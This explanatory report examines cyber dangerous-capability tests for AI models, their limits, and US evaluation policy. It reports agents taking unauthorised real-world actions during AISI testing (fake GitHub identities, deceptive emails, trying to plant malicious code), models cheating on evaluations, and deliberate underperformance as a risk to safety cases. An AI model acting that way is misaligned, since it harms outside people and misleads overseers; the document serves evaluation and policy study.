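# Dangerous-capability tests and evidence from deployment as guides to AI security policy

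## How test results became a basis for AI security policy

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, whether or not it would do so in ordinary use. AI companies and governments use these tests mainly to look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The results now affect whether a company releases a model, who gets access to it, and how closely the company guards it. Since June 2026, they have also affected whether the US government asks to examine a model before release. Hacking is the main example here because there are many tests for it and a growing record of real misuse.

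Tests are appealing because they can be run before harm occurs. But harm also depends on factors that no test includes, such as who uses the model, what defences they face and what breaks if they get through. Records of actual use cover some of these factors, but later and incompletely. The following pages examine what policymakers can learn from each kind of evidence, and when.

A common cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the model must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a prepared system. In a simple version, the testers build a small website whose login page passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, and they put the flag in the administrator's record. The model gets the site's address, a command line and a fixed number of steps. It has to notice that a stray quotation mark makes the login page malfunction, work out that it can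 insert a database command the same way, read the administrator's record and submit the flag. A program checks the answer. If the model finds the flag in six of ten runs, it scores 60%. Public suites such as CyberSecEval, Meta's tests of the cyber security risks and abilities of language models, collect many tasks and report the scores together.

That 60% depends on the setup as much as on the model. With clearer instructions, better tools or a hundred attempts, the same model might have found the flag far more often. Testers call the work of getting a model to show its full ability elicitation, and much of it goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. Testers also remove safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave two models internet access and switched off key filters against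 cyber misuse. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. This is good evidence of what the models can do with the filters off, but much weaker evidence of what happens when an ordinary customer uses them with the filters on.

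### From a score to a decision

A test score of 60% is not enough to determine which safeguards a model needs. Companies set out how they make that decision in safety frameworks, published policies that tie safeguards to test results. The company first describes a threat, such as a gang of modest skill using a model to break into well-defended firms. Nobody can lawfully stage such an attack, so the company chooses a proxy, such as capture-the-flag tasks or attacks on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for trying out multi-step attacks. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it would treat the threat as real, and commits in advance to what it will do when a model reaches that level.

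Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in cyber security if it removes existing bottlenecks that limit how far attackers can scale up their operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI may then release the model only with safeguards it judges sufficient to protect against severe harm. At the next level, "Critical", safeguards must already be in place during development.

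The link between the tests and the thresholds they are meant to inform is weak. OpenAI's threshold concerns real attackers and targets, while the tests produce percentages on prepared tasks, and no formula converts one into the other. People have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and at least twice companies have based that judgment on what they could not rule out. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. In February 2026 OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber security, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from end to end.

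If a model fails proxy tasks that are easier than a real attack, even after testers have made a serious effort to elicit its capabilities, it probably can't carry out the real attack either. A model that passes may still be unable to, because live networks have defenders and test networks usually don't. The tests are therefore better at ruling out dangerous capabilities in weak models than at confirming them in strong ones, and as models improve, fewer are weak enough to rule out.

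### The US benchmark

The US government became involved because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. The company withheld the first version from the public because it feared misuse of the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. In early May the US Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

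On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold, in consultation with other officials. By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Officials may not treat any of these provisions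 as authority for a mandatory licence.

This is the same four-step chain as in the companies' frameworks, but the middle steps are not visible. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out that the order does not specify which factors will determine the threshold. The published wording mentions only what models can do. A different section covers defences, setting up a clearinghouse for government and industry to find software flaws and distribute patches. Nothing in the text connects this work to the threshold, so a year of successful patching would apparently not change it.

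The administration maintains that it met the deadline. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official responded that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

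Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people familiar with a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August. Nolan reported that, by their account, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Under the framework, companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight, appear to be excluded.

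Testing a nearly finished model is a sensible way to learn about the product customers will get, but it comes too late for the weeks or months when the company may already be using the model internally. Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies. The test before release is therefore the last chance to act on a bad result. The most likely defence is that the open-weight models that worry Washington most come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to volunteer for a review involving the NSA.

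It is not clear how far the process has got. In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not disclose whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents, and in September it received a first batch of 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models it covers among the things the public did not know.

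On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld another 30 records in full. Its index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). That date is consistent with the White House's claim to have finished on time. However, one of the grounds for withholding is the exemption for classified information, which is less consistent with what the official said in August.

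It is reasonable to keep a benchmark secret, because developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen, and a public account of what models can break would interest attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the benchmark's predictive validity, which is how well its results forecast what happens outside the test. If covered models turn out to do no more damage than the rest, only the people who set the threshold will be able to tell. Civilian testing may not give outsiders this evidence either. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* reports that, days after the order, the administration asked the Commerce Department's own testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

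Meanwhile, the government had begun to influence releases before its benchmark was due. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them; the administration later lifted the restrictions. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

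The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these steps as licensing in practice, but grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also complained of a "de facto licensing regime." Whatever the steps are called, their timing shows a difficulty for a system built on tests. Officials had previewed what GPT-5.6 could do, but they asked for limits on its release more than a month before the deadline for deciding how much ability was too much.

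On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83*. In early December the six (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, which it owns) agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These dated commitments concern how companies monitor and control their models, which test scores do not measure, and none of them sets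 a capability threshold.

### Hazard, frequency and consequence

Engineers and insurers dealt with a version of this problem long before AI. In a 1981 paper, *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick broke risk down into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The usual names for the answers are hazard, frequency and consequence. For any one kind of attack, the expected loss in a year is

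expected loss = frequency × consequence,

and the total is the sum over all the kinds of attack. For hacking it helps to break frequency down further:

frequency = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds.

A test score settles little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 criminal groups each try to break into 20 firms a year and succeed 2% of the time. That makes 20 break-ins a year, and at $3 million each, the loss is $60 million. Then a new model scores 60% on a set of capture-the-flag tasks, up from 30% for the previous model.

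The same test score could precede any of three outcomes. If the groups already buy ready-made tools that do the same job, the model gives them no uplift, the improvement a user gets over the tools and information already available, and the loss stays at $60 million. If the model instead makes attempts so cheap that each group tries 100 firms, and it doubles their success rate to 4%, there are 200 break-ins and the loss is $600 million. But defenders can use the model too. If they find and patch enough flaws to push the success rate down to 1%, the same 100 attempts per group produce 50 break-ins and a loss of $150 million.

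A capability score identifies a hazard by showing that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. To the extent that real targets resemble the test targets, it also helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is one part of the frequency of successful attacks. If the model can now do work that used to need an expert, the score may also give some indication of the number of attackers. It doesn't measure how many attempts people will make or how much harm a successful attack will do to the victim.

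### What only use can reveal

For those other terms, a policymaker needs deployment observables, things one can measure only when a system is in use. They fall into three groups.

Usage records show what people do with a model. A company that serves a model from its own machines can see requests for help with an intrusion, close the accounts behind them, and sometimes link them to a known threat actor (a person or group that carries out or prepares attacks). These records provide evidence about the number of attackers and attempts, but a developer cannot collect them when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

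Incident records describe harm or attempted harm, such as a theft, a break-in or a hospital system going down. Victims, police and security firms compile them, and some laws now require developers to monitor for and report serious incidents. These records are the closest thing to direct evidence of how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, provided that somebody notices the attack and can tell that AI played a part in it.

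The third group covers adoption and exposure. Adoption is how widely attackers and defenders use AI tools. Exposure is how many potential targets an attack can reach and how well protected they are, for example the number of internet-facing servers still running a version of a program with a known flaw. In the arithmetic above, exposure accounts for much of the difference between a 4% success rate and a 1% one.

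These kinds of evidence become available to policymakers at different times. A test result can be ready before release, when a government or company can still delay a model or restrict it to a few partners. Usage records begin on the first day of use. Incidents may take months to come to light, and by then some of the damage is done. Exposure is a partial exception because the targets are already in use. An official can count unpatched servers before a new model ships, and could in principle consider that count alongside the test score when deciding on the model's release.

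## What cyber capability tests measure

An official comparing a test score with a count of unpatched servers needs to know what kind of test produced the score. In a test of "cyber capability", a model might complete a few lines of someone else's code, answer exam questions about a log file, or spend hours moving through a simulated company network. These tests vary widely in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. CyberSecEval is a good example of this variation. Meta has published four versions since 2023, along with most of the scoring rules and much about the tests' weaknesses. They cover insecure code, compliance with attack requests, exploitation, help to human attackers, and defensive work.

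### Insecure code

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, began with the risk that a model that helps programmers will write unsafe code for them, even when the user is not an attacker. They built the Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 pattern-matching rules for 50 recognised kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. They ran it over a large body of open-source code and turned the code it flagged into test items.

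One such item starts from a C program that calls strcpy, a function that copies text from one part of memory to another without checking that it fits. Text that is too long overwrites whatever sits next to it, and an attacker who controls the text can sometimes use this to take over the program. The model receives the ten lines that come before the call and has to predict what follows. Suppose it writes a strcpy call, as the original programmer did. The detector scans the completion, a rule matches, and the item scores 0. If the model instead uses a copying function with a length limit, and no other rule matches, the item scores 1. The model's result is

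pass rate = completions with no flagged practice ÷ number of items.

In a variant of the test, another language model rewrites the original code as a plain-English instruction, and the tested model writes a program from it. Across all items, seven models from 2023 produced flagged code about 30% of the time.

Every test item comes from a place where the detector flagged a human programmer's code, so the humans' pass rate is zero by construction. The 30% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much insecure code a model writes in ordinary use. When the researchers checked 50 completions per language by hand, 96% of those the detector flagged were insecure, but it caught only 79% of the insecure ones. If those rates hold generally, 300 flags in 1,000 completions would include about 288 insecure completions, and the detector would miss about 77 more, so the true rate would be nearer 36%.

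A bigger problem is that the detector looks for risky coding habits rather than exploitable flaws. Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, in *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, called Meta's work a useful contribution but placed its key drawbacks in the insecure-code detection, which they examined with the help of a language model. Meta's own description of the method gives reasons to agree. A strcpy call that copies a short fixed word into ample space is harmless, but a rule that looks only for the function will flag it. A login check that admits the wrong people because its logic is backwards may match no rule. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, concede that the test covers obviously insecure practices and not subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic. Models may also have been trained on the open-source files. Meta labels the items with their origin so that developers can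 leave those files out, but it can't make them do so.

The test's most striking finding, that better coding models write less secure code, is partly a result of the scoring. Bhatt and colleagues measured coding quality by how closely a completion resembled the original code, which contained the insecure practice. A model that reproduced the strcpy line therefore scored higher on quality but lower on security. Some of the negative relationship may still be real, since Wan and colleagues later found that Meta's large Llama 3 model wrote insecure code more often than the much smaller version.

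Meta left the insecure-code detection test unchanged in the second version of the suite and reused the same items in the third. The test is still in use as part of *CyberSecEval 4*, an implementation of the latest version that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains. In October 2025, Meta corrected a different test, on malware.

### Requests for help with an attack

The other half of the 2023 suite tests whether a model will help someone who wants to attack a computer system. Security professionals wrote sentence fragments, such as a claimed role ("as a security tester"), a request for code, and a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques seen in real cyber attacks. The fragments were combined and then elaborated by a language model to produce 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories of attack.

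The model under test answers each prompt with text or code. A simple program checks the answer for refusal phrases. If it finds none, one language model describes what the answer would mean for an attack, and another judges whether the answer is malicious. The score is the share of responses judged helpful to an attacker. In a hand-checked sample of 465 responses, 94% of those judged helpful were in fact helpful, and the method caught 84% of all the helpful responses.

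Models complied with 52% of requests for help with cyberattacks on average in 2023. The following spring, *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) reported 28% for a newer group of models given the same prompts. The drop doesn't show that the newer models were less dangerous, because the test mostly measures willingness to help. Nobody ran the code or checked whether the answers would fit together into a working attack, so a weak model that gives bad advice can look more dangerous than a strong one that refuses. Willingness matters for a company that serves its model through its own website, but it matters much less for an open-weight model, because a user can retrain the model to stop refusing.

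A developer could also get a perfect score by making the model refuse everything. The second version of the suite therefore added harmless requests that sound suspicious and measured how often models refused them. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these requests, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. Security staff often make such requests, so a model that refuses most of them would be of little use in their work.

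### Exploitation

In the 2024 suite, Meta also began to test hacking ability directly. In these tests, the model receives a self-contained program of about 100 lines and must produce an input that exploits a flaw in it. In the simplest memory test, the program sets aside a fixed space for text and stores a number nearby. The model must work out how much text will overrun the space and what the extra text must contain to change the number to a required value. The model scores 0.5 for overrunning the space and 1 for setting the number correctly.

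This is a cleaner measurement than the compliance score because running the program shows whether the input worked, without a second model having to judge. A generator writes most of the programs at random, so a model can't have memorised them. It also produces a working solution for each one, so all of these items are solvable.

The drawback is that the test programs are far simpler than real software, which is thousands of times longer and in which an attacker must first find the part worth attacking. When Wan and colleagues ran these tests, Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model, beat GPT-4 Turbo by about 22%, but they still judged that language models gave attackers no dramatic uplift. The scores are best read as a lower bound on what the models can do, because the models had no tools and were given one plain prompt. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers at Google had got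 better results by adding tools and several steps of prompting.

The researchers also tested Llama 3 in a small simulation of a ransomware attack, with one attacking machine and one Windows server that had known vulnerabilities. Over 85 runs, the model was good at finding open network ports and sometimes identified a vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed. The researchers again had not tried more elaborate prompting or scaffolds, which a determined user would have tried.

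### Trials with human attackers

None of these tests measures what a model adds to a person's own abilities. That requires observing people as they attempt a task. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them specialists in offensive security and half with technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. The study measured how many phases each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took.

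With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and saved about nine minutes on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Meta reported that the model gave no significant uplift over a search engine. Success rates varied so much between people that the trial could have detected only a large effect, so a smaller uplift remains possible. Everyone did the hour without the model first, so practice may account for some of the novices' improvement.

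A randomised trial avoids that problem. AISI commissioned one from the research organisation RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to leading AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) again found mostly insignificant uplift. On the easiest of three attack chains, access to AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Half of the people with AI access ran into refusals, so the trial measured what a casual misuser gets with the safeguards on, not the most the models can do.

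A month later, however, Claude Code solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands and work through many steps, and the researchers used it with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Their prompts contained no real security knowledge, and they intervened only when processes hung.

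The human trial measured what people could do in eight hours by typing questions into a chatbot and acting on the answers. With an agent, the person hardly takes part, so what they would have misunderstood or given up on no longer affects the result. The comparison is imperfect because the models were also newer, and the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of giving it to novices. But it shows that "uplift" depends on the model, the interface and the group of people together, so a trial that finds little uplift with one interface is poor evidence about another.

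### Defensive tasks

The fourth version of CyberSecEval, from 2025, turned to defensive tasks. One part, AutoPatchBench (Meta, 2025), tests whether an AI system can repair 136 flaws in real C and C++ projects. All of the flaws were found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. Repairs are harder to score than attacks, because the system can stop a crash most quickly by removing the feature that crashes.

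The other part tests the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack. For *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran real malware on an isolated machine and recorded what it did. A model receives the resulting log, which is often as much text as it can process at once, and answers multiple-choice questions about it. The test has 609 of these questions and another 588 based on 45 published reports about attackers and their methods. A question can have several right options, and the model gets credit only if it picks all of them and no others.

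Models of the time got 23–34% of the malware questions right and 43–53% of the questions on reports. Random guessing would have scored 0.63% and 1.7%. The format distorts the scores in both directions, so 34% doesn't mean that a model understands a third of what malware does. All-or-nothing marking lowers scores by giving no credit to a model that finds four of five correct options. But the test also makes the task easier by supplying the log, the right question and a list of options that includes the answer. On a real shift, finding these is often the hard part.

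Deason and colleagues warn against reading a score as a prediction of accuracy in a working security team, and suggest using it only to compare systems. Even comparisons could favour Meta's Llama models, which they used to write the questions, although people checked and edited every question. In the autumn of 2025 a Microsoft team found a bug in the malware test's code, and Meta then corrected the published results. The bug's effect on the scores was probably not small. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* gives malware scores from the teens to the high 20s, presumably from before the correction.

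SentinelLABS mainly objects that such benchmarks treat security as a set of separate questions, when the work is a continuous flow of alerts, dead ends and handovers. None of the four benchmarks it reviewed measures how long a team takes to detect or contain an attack. The criticism is fair and also applies to tests of attack, although SentinelLABS belongs to a security company that competes with CrowdStrike, Meta's partner on the test. AISI seems to have had related doubts about parts of the suite, since its implementation leaves out the automatic patching and autonomous attack prototypes until they have "more grounded implementations".

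### Closer to a real target

Most test designers agree that targets should look more like the ones attackers face. The usual starting point is the capture-the-flag task, in which the intruder must find a hidden string, because it is easy to mark. Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI described the limitations of these tasks in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). He said they typically run on a handful of Linux machines that can all connect to one another. They contain few convincing false trails, require little patient scouting, and rarely include monitoring that could catch the intruder. Solutions to the public ones are often online. Finding the string also doesn't show whether the intruder could have stolen the data or done anything harmful with it.

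Known-vulnerability tests use software that people use instead of invented puzzles. For CVE-Bench, Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois took critical flaws from six weeks of entries in the public vulnerability database, rebuilt 40 of the affected web applications in isolated containers, and asked AI agents to break in. An agent succeeds if it does one of eight kinds of damage, such as logging in as an administrator without permission.

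*CVE-Bench* (Kang, 2025) illustrates how hard it is to mark whether an attack succeeded. An agent can harmlessly prove it has access to a database by making it run a "sleep" command. But a marking program that searched the database's records for that word would also pass an agent that had only tried to log in under the username "sleep". Each application in the benchmark needed its own marking program.

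In April 2025 the best agents succeeded about 10% of the time on CVE-Bench when they had no description of the flaw. An earlier agent from the group behind CVE-Bench had managed up to 60% on a different set of 15 vulnerabilities. Models have improved enormously since then, so neither score is a good guide to what they can do now, but the gap suggests how much a score can depend on which flaws the testers pick. CVE-Bench is itself a selective sample, since the group dropped about half of its candidates, mostly because it could no longer obtain the software or something else the attack required.

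CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2025, is similar but uses a much larger collection of flaws in open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a known flaw and the unpatched code, and has to produce an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. The code is realistic in size, but the test doesn't involve a network, and turning a crash into a working attack takes further work.

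Scenario tests try to simulate a whole organisation. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, distinguishes three levels: a single task, a path of several steps, and a whole campaign in which the model can make bad choices and has to recover from them. Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents but builds each environment from scratch and keeps it private. The simulated firms have internal websites, old misconfigured systems, monitoring that reacts to the intruder, and simulated employees who differ in how easily they can be fooled. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and human behaviour of a real organisation, and that its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

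Cyber ranges overlap with this. AISI builds its own ranges from virtual machines, so it can include Windows computers, put firewalls between parts of the network and measure effects other than a captured string. In early 2025 its ranges started with the attacker already inside the network, so they didn't test the initial break-in.

| Design | Target | What counts as success | Realistic features it lacks |
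|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | A few prepared servers | Submitting the hidden string | Defenders, false trails, a complex network |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with published flaws | One of eight kinds of damage | Defenders, a surrounding network |
| CyberGym | Open-source code with known flaws | A crash in the unpatched version only | A live system, defenders, a full attack |
| CyScenarioBench | Invented firms with simulated staff | Progress along a path or through a campaign | Real people, the full disorder of a working firm |
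| AISI's cyber ranges | Networks of many machines | Reaching a set objective | Active defenders, the initial break-in |

The most important omission from these tests is active defenders, people who can notice an attack and respond. The omission has become more pressing as models have improved. By the spring of 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Sperisen and colleagues think that tests on passive systems are close to saturation, the point at which most strong models score near the top, and they want future tests to include active defenders. They note that such tests would be slow and expensive, and that the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

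Attack-and-defence contests already offer a cheaper alternative. Two sides get identical systems, and each has to protect its own while breaking into the other's. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studies autonomous agents in both roles. The contests penalise a side whose own services stop working, so switching off a server isn't a viable defence. They don't reproduce the imbalance of a real attack, where the attacker chooses the time and the defender has a business to run.

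Tests are also unrealistic in a way that is harder to remove, because a test item usually has a solution and the model can usually tell that it is taking a test. Knowing that a solution exists can change how a model searches for it. Models can also look for shortcuts that no real target would offer. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automatic marker may give a flag obtained by cheating the same credit as one the model earned, so testers now read the record of what the model did as well as the score. Kang's group also had an AI agent try to cheat on every CVE-Bench task before release.

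### Realism and safety

The most realistic setting for a hacking test is the real internet, but agents tested there can act against real people and organisations, as they did during AISI testing in July 2026. The institute was comparing an older cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

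AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions, which came from 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A maintainer spotted the code and refused it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

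The one-in-five rate is not a reliable guide to other settings, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and material that earlier ones had left online. This reuse also affects what the test measures, since the result of an agent that picks up where another stopped does not show what it could have done alone. Sperisen and colleagues saw the same thing on a small scale when one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target.

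According to AISI, the agents were trying to finish the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the intended limits, but similar behaviour also occurred when the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. No system was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran, so AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

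Within an hour of the alert, AISI had terminated all the runs. It also stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Since then it has required testers to justify internet access, and it has been adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that some models also took offensive action in the real world during its tests, after a few environments were accidentally left with internet access.

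Tighter controls make the tests safer but somewhat less informative. An agent limited to approved sites can't improvise with whatever it finds online, the way a real attacker's agent can. Testers can instead simulate the outside world. AISI did this in September and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. How far such a result applies outside the simulation depends partly on whether the model treats the two settings alike. This is still unclear after the July incident, because AISI could not say in its report when the agent understood that it was acting on real people, or how far it believed that they were part of the exercise.

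## Why a test result goes out of date

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it has shown that it can break into similar networks, and later events won't change that. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or may have run out of steps, misread the instructions or needed a tool that a real attacker would have given it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do.

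GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws in the memory test from the second version of CyberSecEval when it was given Meta's plain prompt. When Google's Project Naptime put the same model in a better scaffold, the model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

Chance also makes failures hard to interpret. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures don't rule out a fairly capable model. And an attacker may not need a high success rate. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 92% for 50 attempts.

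### What a negative result has to assume

A developer that wants to release a model without special safeguards often relies on a negative result anyway. It can make its reasoning explicit in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, drew up a template for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The template sets out an "inability argument" that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it can't do the dangerous things, even with its safeguards off.

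The argument starts with a specific threat, such as a person with no technical training using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer looks for the easiest threats of this kind, reasoning that a model that can't help with those won't help with harder ones. It then chooses proxy tasks and a threshold, as in a company's safety framework. In this example, the proxies are capture-the-flag tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, and the threshold is the level of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". If the model can't raise the novice to that level, the developer concludes that this threat is not a concern.

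That conclusion depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

| What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The developer has identified the easiest routes to serious harm | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real attack | The model gets in by a route the tasks don't cover |
| The threshold matches what real attackers can do | Volunteers in a baseline study lack an attacker's motivation |
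| Testers brought out the model's full ability | An attacker has a better scaffold or better training data |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Extra training, the main check for this, doesn't bring out the hidden ability |
| The developer will notice new kinds of attack and respond | Harm spreads too fast, or the company is reluctant to withdraw a product |

The second assumption is demanding because, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out, a proxy task supports the argument only if the real attack requires the skill it tests. If a model can talk an employee into giving up a password, its failure at memory exploits is weak evidence that it couldn't get into the system.

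Some of these assumptions can hold on the day of the test and fail a few months later. In other safety-critical industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Goemans and colleagues propose something similar, in which the developer watches for new attacks and elicitation methods, has a procedure for revising the argument, and keeps an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They also recommend cautious thresholds, so that a modest improvement after the test doesn't immediately make the model dangerous, but some improvements have been much larger than that.

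### What changes after the test

The best-measured change is in the computing power used per attempt. Testers usually cap this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the strongest models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because AISI was presumably extrapolating beyond the longest task in the suite, which took 12 hours as of May 2026.

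Even the higher scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten models' attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token cap. No model succeeded at The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take an expert about 20 hours.

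Attackers can easily afford budgets like these. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, the average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve. The gains came slowly, since each doubling of the budget raised the share of tasks solved by roughly the same number of percentage points.

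The models in these tests received feedback on whether each answer was right. This is fairly realistic for hacking, because an intruder usually knows when a break-in has worked. In medicine, where a model has less chance to check its own work, extra tokens made almost no difference.

The token cap also affects how fast models appear to be improving, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models from the past year, AISI's trend line is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An official who follows the low-budget scores would therefore underestimate both how capable the models are and how quickly they are improving.

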